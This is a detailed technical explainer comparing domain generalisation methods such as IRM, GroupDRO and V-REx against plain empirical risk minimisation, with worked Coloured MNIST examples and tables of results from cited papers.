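# Domain generalisation algorithms compared with plain training: IRM, V-REx, GroupDRO, DANN, CORAL and mixup across architectures

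## What is domain generalisation, and what does plain training do?

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a model on data from several known sources so that it predicts well on a source it has never seen. Each source, such as one hospital, one camera or one drawing style, is called a domain or environment. The problem arises wherever a model has to work in a new domain without being retrained on data from it. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) gives medical imaging across hospitals, industrial fault detection and autonomous driving as examples.

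Six of the best-known algorithms for domain generalisation are invariant risk minimisation (IRM), variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), domain-adversarial training (DANN), correlation alignment (CORAL) and mixup. They are compared with plain training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools all the training data and minimises the average error. ERM is a strong baseline despite its simplicity. Napoli and Borin ran more than 410,000 experiments on phone motion sensor data and found that other training objectives rarely beat it consistently.

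Still, a model trained in the plain way can make many more errors in a new domain. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured this with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. They trained an image classifier of the time on photographs from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of the animal images taken at those locations on other days and 41% of those taken at nine new locations. The overall mix of species was similar in both sets, so a change in the animals probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each image to the animal cut the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still over twice the rate at familiar ones.

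### Domains, risk and the worst case

Formally, a domain *e* is a joint distribution $P_e(X, Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The domains share one set of labels but have different distributions. Napoli and Borin count a new user, device or sensor position as a change of domain because it alters the process that generates the data. They exclude unit conversions and rescaling, which leave that process unchanged.

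The risk of a model $f$ on domain *e* is its expected loss there:

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how bad one prediction is. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. A confident mistake therefore has a much higher loss than one made with low confidence.

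The model can be split into two parts, $f = w \circ \varphi$. The featuriser $\varphi$ turns an input into a list of numbers, its features, and the classifier $w$, typically the last layer of the network, turns those features into a prediction. Several of the six algorithms add constraints on $\varphi$ and train $w$ as usual.

The goal is low risk on a domain that was absent from training. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, state it as a worst case:

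$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R_e(f)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains the training domains and all the related domains that might appear later. A model's score is its performance on the domain where it does worst. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) sets a more modest goal of good performance on one unseen test domain. Its benchmark measures this by holding out one domain at a time.

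Much depends on which domains $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ includes. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example in which the pictures in the new domain stay the same, but everything formerly labelled "cat" is now a "dog" and vice versa. No algorithm could prepare for that change or detect it from the unlabelled pictures. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) conclude more generally that the choice of possible test domains is itself an assumption. Having several training domains gives some evidence for that choice, because a new domain may differ from them in ways similar to how they differ from each other.

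Domain adaptation is a related problem with a looser rule about training data. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) defines adaptation as allowing data from the target domain during training, typically without labels, and generalisation as allowing none. For example, if the hospital where a model will be used can supply unlabelled scans before training ends, the problem is adaptation. DANN and CORAL both began as adaptation methods, but in domain generalisation they can only compare the training domains with one another.

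### What plain training minimises

ERM ignores the domain boundaries. With $n$ training examples in the pool, it looks for

$$\min_f \; \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

The same quantity is an average of the losses in each domain, weighted by the domain's share of the examples. A hospital that contributes ten times as many scans as another has ten times the influence. The hospital a scan came from does not otherwise affect the average.

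The justification for this assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution. If so, the average loss on a large sample is close to the true risk, and theorems from the 1980s bound the difference. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) stresses that these theorems depend entirely on the shared distribution. If the distribution changes at all, the classical theory does not rule out that a network that separated cats from dogs almost perfectly in training will start to swap the two, although no practitioner expects this. So the theory does not explain why ERM often works on data from a new distribution, or why it fails when it does.

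Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say this assumption is untestable in every use of ERM. They say the same of the assumptions behind competing algorithms, each of which assumes that a particular property holds across domains.

The common practice of shuffling data before splitting it into training and test sets hides the difficulty. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures of writers. Shuffling makes the assumption roughly true, at least for the test set, but it also discards information about which patterns hold across writers, which domain generalisation relies on.

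### Kinds of shift, and cows on beaches

A joint distribution can change in several ways, and they are not equally harmful to plain training.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation of label to input, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs faces covariate shift when it is tested on cartoons of them, because a cartoon cat is still a cat but the training data included no cartoons. One predictor can in principle be right in every domain, so pooling the data is not in itself a mistake, but the pooled data may contain few examples near the new inputs.

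Under concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ itself changes. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of soft drinks in the United States, where the right word for the same drink depends on the region. No single answer is best everywhere, so knowing where the speaker comes from would help more than any amount of pooled data. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that when the best classifier varies substantially with the domain, methods that ignore domain information are suboptimal.

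Label shift means that the frequencies of the labels change while the inputs belonging to each label look the same as before. Influenza causes the same symptoms in August as in January, but many more patients have it in January. The categories overlap here, because a change in how common a disease is also changes the probability that a given cough is influenza. (*Ego4OOD* (2026), a benchmark for video recognition, uses the name "prior shift" for a change in label frequencies.)

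In the best-known example of plain training failing, Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a dataset in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network can get a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will then miss a cow on a sandy beach. Beery and colleagues found a similar failure in a commercial image tagger. It tagged a photograph of a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a photograph of cows on a beach, its top five tags included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but no cow or other animal.

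Grass is a spurious feature in this example because it predicts the label in training, but its link to the label changes in other domains. Considering the whole image, the cow on the beach is a case of covariate shift, since a cow on a beach is still a cow. For a model that uses only the background, it is concept shift, because green no longer predicts the label as it did in training, so the choice of features can turn a mild problem into a severe one.

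Comparing separate domains can expose the spurious link. Suppose 80% of the cows in pictures from one country stand in pastures, and 90% in pictures from another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries but differs between them, whereas a cow's shape identifies it as a cow in both. Pooling the data hides this difference by combining the two rates into one average.

### Coloured MNIST and the two rules

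Arjovsky and colleagues turned the cow story into a task small enough to work out by hand, Coloured MNIST. They made it from the MNIST digits in four steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, the one to predict.
3. Copy the final label into a colour code, and flip the code with probability 20% in the first training domain, 10% in the second and 90% in the test domain.
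4. Paint the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The label noise matters as much as the colouring. Without it, shape would predict the label perfectly, and a network could reach zero loss without using colour. The noise lowers shape's accuracy to 75%, while colour predicts the label with 80% and 90% accuracy in the two training domains and 10% in the test domain.

*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) classes the task as concept shift. For example, a green digit from the upper half, such as a 7, has a shape that points to label 1 and a colour that points to label 0. By Bayes' rule, the probability that its label is 1 is 43% in the first training domain, 25% in the second and 96% in the test domain. There is also some covariate shift, because shape and colour agree in 65%, 70% and 30% of the images in these domains, respectively. Label frequencies do not change.

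Now compare two fixed rules. The colour rule predicts 1 for red and 0 for green, always with 85% confidence. The shape rule predicts 1 for the digits 5 to 9 and 0 for the rest, always with 75% confidence. A rule that is right with frequency $a$ and states confidence $q$ has the cross-entropy risk

$$R = -a \ln q - (1-a)\ln(1-q)$$

For colour in the first training domain, this is 0.8 × 0.1625 + 0.2 × 1.8971, or about 0.509. The colour rule's average accuracy over two training domains of equal size is 85%, which is also the fixed confidence that minimises its average training risk. Likewise, 75% is the best fixed confidence for the shape rule.

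| Domain | Colour: accuracy | Colour: risk | Shape: accuracy | Shape: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 80% | 0.509 | 75% | 0.562 |
| Second training domain | 90% | 0.336 | 75% | 0.562 |
| Average of the two | 85% | 0.423 | 75% | 0.562 |
| Test domain | 10% | 1.724 | 75% | 0.562 |

ERM selects colour because its average training risk is 0.423, compared with 0.562 for shape. Colour also has the lower risk in each training domain separately, so the averaging does not explain the choice. More data would not change it either, because these are exact risks with no sampling error. In the test domain, the colour rule is wrong nine times in ten, with 85% confidence each time. Its risk there is 1.724, far above the 0.693 from always predicting 50%. Shape has the lower worst-case risk over all three domains, at 0.562 compared with 1.724 for colour.

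A real network can combine the two features instead of choosing between them. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and calculated the predictor that minimises the average squared error over the two training domains. This predictor is 94% confident when shape and colour agree. When they disagree, it follows colour with 65% confidence. Shape changes the predictor's confidence but never its decision, so it is wrong on 90% of the test domain, the same as the colour rule.

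The same probabilities also minimise cross-entropy. They reduce the average training risk, which is the quantity ERM minimises, to about 0.354. This is well below the training risk of either simple rule, but the test risk is about 1.381.

Trained networks come close to this calculation. Arjovsky and colleagues' ERM network scored 17.1% in the test domain. In *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, an ERM network's features formed two clusters, one for each colour.

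The colour rule's risk changes from 0.509 in one training domain to 0.336 in the other, while the shape rule's risk stays at 0.562. This difference is a warning that the colour rule may be unreliable in new domains. ERM doesn't use it, but an algorithm that keeps the domains separate could. We can therefore test each of the six algorithms by scoring both rules on the quantity it minimises and checking whether the shape rule now scores lower. IRM and V-REx change the loss. IRM penalises features that need a different classifier in each domain, and V-REx penalises the variance of the domains' risks. GroupDRO changes the weights on the domains, giving more weight to those with the highest loss. DANN and CORAL change the features. DANN trains them to defeat a second network that predicts the domain, and CORAL matches their means and covariances across domains. Mixup changes the data, replacing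 single examples with blends of two examples and their labels.

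## How does invariant risk minimisation work, and when does it fail?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trusts a feature only if it supports the same predictions in every training domain. Arjovsky and colleagues phrase this as a search for a featuriser $\varphi$ on which a single classifier $w$ is the best possible one in each domain:

$$\min_{\varphi,\,w} \sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\varphi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\varphi) \ \text{ for every training domain } e$$

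The constraint holds if, with the featuriser frozen, the same last layer is optimal for every domain. For squared error and cross-entropy, this means the average label for given features, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \varphi(X)]$, is the same in every domain. Grass fails this test in the example of cows photographed in two countries.

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) gives a philosophical defence of this idea. Its example is a hypothetical language model whose training text endlessly repeats that the capital of France is Berlin. Repetition makes the sentence likely without making it true. On this account, people recognise a statement as true because it stays the same across channels of information, and in IRM the domains serve as those channels.

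### A cause and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the principle with three variables. $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of it:

$$X_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. The task is to predict $Y$ by linear regression, and the best coefficients depend on which inputs the regression uses:

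| Inputs used | Best prediction when σ² = 10 | Best prediction when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause only | 1.000 X₁ | 1.000 X₁ |
| Effect only | 0.952 X₂ | 0.976 X₂ |
| Both | 0.091 X₁ + 0.909 X₂ | 0.048 X₁ + 0.952 X₂ |

Only the regression on the cause has the same coefficient in both domains. ERM, using both inputs on the pooled data, puts a weight of about 0.94 on the effect and 0.06 on the cause. Its mean squared error is about 0.94, compared with 15 for the cause alone, so the effect looks far more useful in training. But if a new domain fixes $X_2$ at one million regardless of $Y$, ERM's predictions are wrong by about 940,000, while the regression on $X_1$ works as before.

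A regression that uses no inputs and always predicts zero is also invariant, so the objective includes the risk as well as the constraint.

### From the principle to IRMv1

The constrained problem is hard to solve directly because checking one candidate featuriser requires finding the best classifier for it in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the problem with a single loss, IRMv1, which they derive in several steps.

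"Invariant Risk Minimization" turns the constraint into a penalty, weighted against the risk by a number $\lambda$. The penalty has to measure how far $w$ is from optimal in each domain. A seemingly natural choice, the squared distance between $w$ and the domain's own best classifier, can lead gradient descent away from the right answer. Suppose the features are $X_1$ and $cX_2$, $w$ uses only the first of them, and the right answer is $c = 0$. As $c$ shrinks towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger weight on $cX_2$, so the distance grows without limit and drops to zero only at $c = 0$.

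For squared error, the best classifier solves a set of linear equations. The distance to it is a poor penalty because finding that classifier requires inverting a matrix. Arjovsky and colleagues skip the inversion and measure how badly $w$ violates the equations. In the example, the penalty becomes $c^2\sigma^4$, which falls smoothly to zero at $c = 0$. Up to a constant factor, this penalty is the squared gradient of the risk with respect to $w$, and a gradient of zero means that no small change to $w$ would reduce the risk.

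There is still a loophole. Dividing the features by ten and multiplying $w$ by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, yet cuts the penalty a hundredfold. Fixing $w$ closes it, and costs nothing in principle because $\varphi$ can absorb any rescaling. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a single fixed number, $w = 1$, is enough to check whether some set of features has a common optimal classifier. The squared gradient can also be computed for other losses, such as cross-entropy, which gives the final form:

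$$\min_{\varphi} \sum_{e} \left[ R_e(\varphi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w\cdot\varphi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right]$$

Here $\varphi$ is the whole network, including its last layer, and training never changes the "dummy" classifier $w$. The penalty for a domain is zero when scaling all the network's outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the risk there. Scaling up a classifier's outputs makes every prediction more confident, so the penalty is positive when the model is, overall, too confident or not confident enough in that domain.

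A small batch of data gives a noisy gradient, and squaring it would inflate the penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the gradients from two independent batches of the same domain, which gives the correct penalty on average.

The loss works as intended on the linear example. For a predictor $v_1X_1 + v_2X_2$, the penalty in a domain is zero only if

$$\sigma^2\,(v_1^2 + 2v_1v_2 + 2v_2^2 - v_1 - 2v_2) + v_2^2 = 0$$

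This can hold for both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$ only if $v_2 = 0$, and then $v_1$ must be 0 or 1. Two domains therefore leave only two possible predictors, the cause itself and the constant zero. The cause has the lower mean squared error, 15 compared with 30, so IRM selects it when $\lambda$ is very large.

### The two rules on Coloured MNIST

The same calculation can score the colour and shape rules. For a rule that is right with frequency $a$ and always states confidence $q$, the derivative in the penalty is

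$$(q-a)\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The colour rule predicts with 85% confidence but is right 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other. The derivative is about 0.087 in the first domain and −0.087 in the second, so the penalty is about 0.0075 in each. The shape rule's confidence matches its accuracy of 75%, so its penalty is zero.

With $\lambda = 10$, the colour rule still has the better (lower) score, at 0.498 per domain compared with 0.562 for the shape rule. The shape rule scores better once $\lambda$ exceeds about 19, and at $\lambda = 100$ the colour rule's score is 1.175. This compares only two fixed rules. A network can also learn a less confident colour rule or any mixture of colour and shape, so the threshold is not a recommended setting.

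Arjovsky and colleagues trained a small multilayer network ten times with each method. They also trained one with ERM on greyscale images, so it could not use colour.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM removed most of the damage. The remaining gap of about four points between its training and test accuracy suggests that its networks still used colour a little, since a rule based only on shape would do equally well in both. The result also makes IRM look somewhat better than it should because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, the original hyperparameters were chosen using the test domain. That information would not be available in a real application.

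### How many domains are enough?

Low risk and a zero penalty in the training domains are useful only if the invariance carries over to new ones. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does for linear models, under some conditions. The label must depend linearly on some hidden variables in the same way everywhere, and the inputs must be a linear mixture of these and other variables from which the stable ones can be recovered. The training domains must also differ enough that none is redundant. If the input has $d$ dimensions and the featuriser keeps $r$ of them, the guarantee needs more than

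$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training domains. With 20 input dimensions and 10 kept, that is more than 12. Keeping more dimensions lowers the number, but for a fixed proportion kept it still grows with the size of the input.

Arjovsky and colleagues call this requirement pessimistic. In their simulations, with ten causal and ten non-causal inputs, IRM had only three training domains but still estimated the weights more accurately than ERM in all eight variants, mostly by orders of magnitude. They had no corresponding theorem for nonlinear models.

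In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed IRM for classification using a linear model with two kinds of hidden features: invariant features, whose link to the label is the same in every domain, and environmental features, whose link varies by domain. With unlimited data from each domain, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more training domains than environmental features. Otherwise, the solution to the IRM problem uses some environmental features.

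A small case based on their proof shows why. Suppose three numbers describe each picture of a cow or camel: one for the animal's shape, one for grass and one for sky. Cows and camels are equally common, and each number has a variance of 1. The average shape value is 1 for cows in every domain. The average grass and sky values for cows are 1.5 and 0.5 in domain A, and 0.5 and 1.5 in domain B. For camels, all the averages have the opposite sign.

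Grass alone has a different link to the label in each domain, and so does sky. But their sum averages 2 for cows in both domains, so the best classifier for the sum is the same in both, and IRM has no reason to reject it. Now consider a test domain in which the background averages from domain A change sign:

| Features used | Accuracy in domains A and B | Accuracy in the test domain |
|---|---|---|
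| Shape | 84% | 84% |
| Grass plus sky | 92% | 8% |
| Shape, and grass plus sky | 96% | 28% |

The predictor in the last row satisfies the IRM constraint and has the lowest risk, so IRM selects it, as does ERM. A third training domain in which grass and sky added up to 3 would expose the problem, consistent with the rule that two environmental features need three domains. The sum behaves identically in A and B, so any method trained on only those two domains would need outside knowledge to reject it as spurious.

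### Nonlinear features

With nonlinear featurisers, adding domains may not help unless they cover most of what could appear at test time. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a predictor that uses only the invariant features when an input's environmental features lie close to those of a training domain. For all other inputs, it behaves like ERM.

Almost all the training data falls in the region where this predictor behaves well, so its penalty is tiny. With 100 environmental features and one choice of the region's size, the proof shows that at most about four in a million training examples fall outside it. A realistic sample might contain none of them. But in a sufficiently different test domain, almost every input falls outside the region, and the predictor makes the same predictions as ERM. If the environmental features there point strongly enough to the wrong label, its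 error rate can exceed 97%.

The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and that IRM barely penalises it. It does not show that gradient descent would find it, and a network that ignored the background might be easier to learn. The proof does give reason to doubt that each new domain narrows down the nonlinear solutions as it does the linear ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several alternatives to IRM, including V-REx.

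### A predictor that evades the penalty

Kamath and colleagues found that a model can satisfy IRMv1 while relying on a spurious feature, even with unlimited data and a very large $\lambda$. This problem is specific to IRMv1, which only checks whether multiplying the outputs by one common factor would improve them, whereas the original principle compares classifiers in general.

Their two-bit version of Coloured MNIST is small enough to show this exactly. Code the label, shape and colour as +1 or −1, and let the loss be half the squared error. Suppose that shape is wrong 10% of the time everywhere, while colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training domain, 30% in the other and 90% in the test domain. Every predictor in the table below gives an output with the same sign as the shape, but the size of the output can depend on whether the colour agrees:

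| Predictor | Output when colour agrees | Output when colour disagrees | Average training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| ERM | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The predictor in the middle row uses colour, yet its penalty is zero in both training domains. It is too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These errors cancel, so multiplying all its outputs by one number would not improve them overall. Its training loss is lower than the shape rule's, so IRMv1 selects it, but its test loss is higher than ERM's. More domains of the same kind would not help, because its penalty is zero for every error rate of colour.

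All three predictors follow shape and are right 90% of the time in the test domain, so the harm here is limited to confidence. For predictors that treat the two labels symmetrically, this kind of solution exists only when shape is wrong less than about 15% of the time. In the original Coloured MNIST, shape is wrong 25% of the time. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks, IRMv1 and ERM performed about the same.

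They also found that exact invariance is fragile when data is limited. Suppose shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in two domains, but 74.8% and 75.3% of the time in the samples drawn from them. The best classifier then differs slightly between the samples, so a strict constraint would reject shape along with colour. A finite $\lambda$ allows small differences, but the method provides no way to decide how large they can be.

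### Why IRMv1 is hard to train

Even when the right solution minimises the objective, gradient descent may not reach it. A network that gives every image a 50% probability has zero penalty, and most networks start close to that state. To reach the shape rule from there, a network has to become gradually more confident, and the penalty is positive along the way. At 60% confidence, the shape rule's penalty is about 0.0037. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, this adds 37 to the loss, whereas going all the way from guessing to the shape rule lowers the risk by only 0.13.

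Practitioners work around this by changing $\lambda$ during training. Kamath and colleagues describe a schedule that starts with $\lambda = 1$, so that the network can learn useful features, and later raises it to between 100 and 1,000,000. The network first learns to use colour and then has to unlearn it, so the result can depend on the timing and size of the jump, which are hard to choose without a test domain.

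*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) shows how badly IRM training can fail. It compares an ordinary penalty with the augmented Lagrangian method, a form of constrained optimisation that adjusts the weight on a constraint according to how far the model still violates it. The table gives the risks on two versions of Coloured MNIST. The oracle is a reference model that does not rely on the spurious colour.

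| Method | Version A: training | Version A: test | Version B: training | Version B: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.36 | 1.44 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, ordinary penalty | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Oracle | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

A model that always predicts 50% has a risk of 0.69. With the ordinary penalty, IRMv1 apparently learned nothing on either version, although its test risk was still lower than ERM's. Constrained optimisation helped on version B, but the test risk was about twice the oracle's.

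### Repairs

MRI-v1, the most successful repair in that comparison, reverses IRM's condition. IRM requires the average label for given features to be the same across domains, while MRI requires the average output for a given label to be the same. This rules out the evasive predictor in the two-bit case, because its average output for the positive label is 0.70 in one training domain and 0.63 in the other. MRI's condition also has a weakness. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that methods that match features separately for each label can fail if the causal features become more or less common. For example, if one group of writers produced more sevens and another more fives, a good shape feature could look unstable.

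Information-bottleneck IRM keeps the original condition and adds a penalty on how much information the features carry. If several sets of features pass the invariance test, training should prefer the most compact. This could remove a redundant background feature, but the most compact set may not be the right one. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor using only environmental features can satisfy the IRM constraint and still make fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor. In the cow example, the sum of grass and sky is a single number, so it is as compact as shape, and it is more accurate in training.

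Multi-objective training deals with the choice of $\lambda$ by treating the risk and the penalty as separate goals and looking for updates that reduce both, which may prevent one from overwhelming the other. However, neither this nor constrained optimisation can fix a penalty that is already zero for the wrong predictor, or supply domains missing from the data.

### When the conditions are met

Some of these problems disappear in simpler models. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRMv1 without any of these repairs on text classification. They trained only a linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model whose weights stayed fixed. They added misleading cues to three datasets in three ways. In one, they inserted "pine" or "ash" throughout film descriptions, so that the word usually matched the film's genre. The cue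 differed in strength between two training domains, and its correlation with the label was reversed in the test domain.

IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations of dataset and cue, by 7 to 58 percentage points. On the film descriptions with inserted words, ERM scored 14.7% and IRM 72.8%. But IRM scored 2 to 12 points lower than ERM on new data from the training domains, where the cue was still useful. IRM's advantage tended to be larger when the cue's strength differed more between the two training domains. When the strength was the same in both, IRM had no difference to detect and behaved like ERM.

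These conditions favour IRM, and so does the choice of $\lambda$, which Grunenwald and colleagues selected by accuracy in the test domain. In the same search, however, when a hidden common cause produced both the cue and the label, ERM beat every setting of IRM on all three datasets, on average across different cue strengths.

IRM also did well with a bias that occurs naturally in text. Grunenwald and colleagues took biographies from pairs of professions and resampled them so that gender predicted the profession in training but was misleading at test time. Over ten pairs, average test accuracy rose from 43% with ERM to 79% with IRM. When the cue was instead a famous actor's name inserted into film reviews, IRM with $\lambda = 10$ barely beat ERM, scoring 74.5% against 73.9%. Raising $\lambda$ to 100 made the model much less sensitive to the names but lowered its accuracy to 70.4%.

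All nine main tests kept the classes equally common in every domain. This matters when the label helps to produce the input. If thrillers become rarer, for example, the same description is less likely to belong to a thriller. The best prediction then depends on the domain, which conflicts with IRM's requirement of a single classifier for all domains.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect such uneven results. The researchers found that under covariate shift, ERM and IRM approach the same solution as the data grows, and neither is clearly better when data is limited. IRM has an advantage when the shift involves hidden common causes or effects of the label, because ERM can then remain biased however much data it has.

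IRM can also fail when a large network is trained end to end, a problem the fixed featuriser avoids. If the network can memorise its training data, it predicts every label correctly with near certainty. The risk in each domain and its gradient are then almost zero whichever features the network uses, so the penalty no longer distinguishes colour from shape. Grunenwald and colleagues leave fully trained language models to future work. For image networks, *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) cites earlier benchmarks in which IRM failed to improve on ERM once the hyperparameter search was restricted.

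## How do GroupDRO and V-REx use the separate risks of each domain?

GroupDRO and V-REx both calculate the risk in each training domain separately, giving $R_1$ to $R_m$. ERM minimises the average of these risks, GroupDRO minimises the largest, and V-REx minimises their sum plus a penalty on their variance. GroupDRO and V-REx use only the network's losses, so both work with any architecture.

### GroupDRO's objective and training loop

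Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied the following objective for large neural networks:

$$\min_f \; \max_{g} \; R_g(f)$$

Here $g$ is a group, which can be a whole domain or a combination of a label and an attribute, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Every training example needs a group label, but the model does not need one at test time.

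The objective also bounds the risk on test sets that mix the groups in new proportions. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. This bound is not guaranteed for test data that is not a mixture of the training groups.

A simple way to minimise the largest risk would be to train only on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Their version gives each group a weight $q_g$, starting with equal weights that add up to 1, and repeats four steps:

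1. Draw an example from one of the groups and calculate its loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the network with the gradient of the loss, multiplied by the group's weight.

On Coloured MNIST, with the two training domains as groups, the colour rule has a risk of 0.509 in the domain where colour matches the label 80% of the time (the 80% domain) and 0.336 in the 90% domain. With $\eta = 0.1$, one update multiplies the two weights by 1.052 and 1.034. After rescaling, they move from 0.5 each to 0.504 and 0.496. These changes compound, so if the losses stayed the same for 100 updates, the weights would be 0.85 and 0.15.

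In real training the losses change too, because extra weight on a group tends to reduce its loss. The loop takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the models produced during training are averaged, the worst-group risk of the result approaches the lowest possible value, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The proof does not extend to neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

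### The choice of groups

GroupDRO can select either rule on Coloured MNIST, depending on how we divide the data:

| Groups | Colour rule: worst risk | Shape rule: worst risk |
|---|---|---|
| The two training domains | 0.509 | 0.562 |
| The four combinations of label and colour | 1.897 | 0.562 |

With domains as groups, GroupDRO still learns to predict from colour, because colour has the lower risk in both domains. It eventually puts all its weight on the 80% domain, where the risk is higher, but a model trained on that domain alone also uses colour. Trained networks also rely on colour in practice. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, which introduced V-REx, Krueger and colleagues report a test accuracy of 22.3% for this version of GroupDRO and 17.1% for ERM.

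Suppose we pool the two domains and group the images by label and colour instead. In two of the four groups, such as green digits with label 1, the colour rule is always wrong with 85% confidence, so its risk is $-\ln 0.15$, or 1.897. The shape rule is right 75% of the time in every group. No mixture of colour and shape can improve on the shape rule's worst risk, because when the four groups have equal weight, red is equally common with either label and colour doesn't help predict the label.

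In any mixture of the two training domains, colour predicts the correct label for 80% to 90% of images. In the test domain it does so for only 10%, so the test domain is not such a mixture. It is, however, a mixture of the label-colour groups, with 90% of its images from the groups that are rare in training. If GroupDRO uses those groups, its guarantee therefore covers the test domain.

To form these groups, someone has to know in advance that colour is misleading and then label the colour of every training image. Domain labels are usually much easier to get, since a hospital normally knows which scans are its own. When GroupDRO has the right groups, it performs about as well as calculated. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), it reached 73.1% accuracy on the worst group of a Coloured MNIST dataset and 74.8% on average.

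### Experiments on rare groups

Sagawa and colleagues tested GroupDRO on three datasets in which an attribute predicts the label for most examples but misleads for a few:

- **Waterbirds** has 4,795 training images, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The smallest group is 56 waterbirds on land.
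- **CelebA** has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell blond from dark hair, and gender is the misleading attribute. The smallest group is 1,387 blond men.
- **MultiNLI** has 206,175 training pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions. The smallest group is 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

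They used ResNet-50, a standard image network, for the images and BERT, a language model, for the text. Both started from pretrained weights. The table gives accuracy on test data, with the average weighted by each group's share of the training data.

| Dataset | Training | ERM: average | ERM: worst group | GroupDRO: average | GroupDRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
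| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
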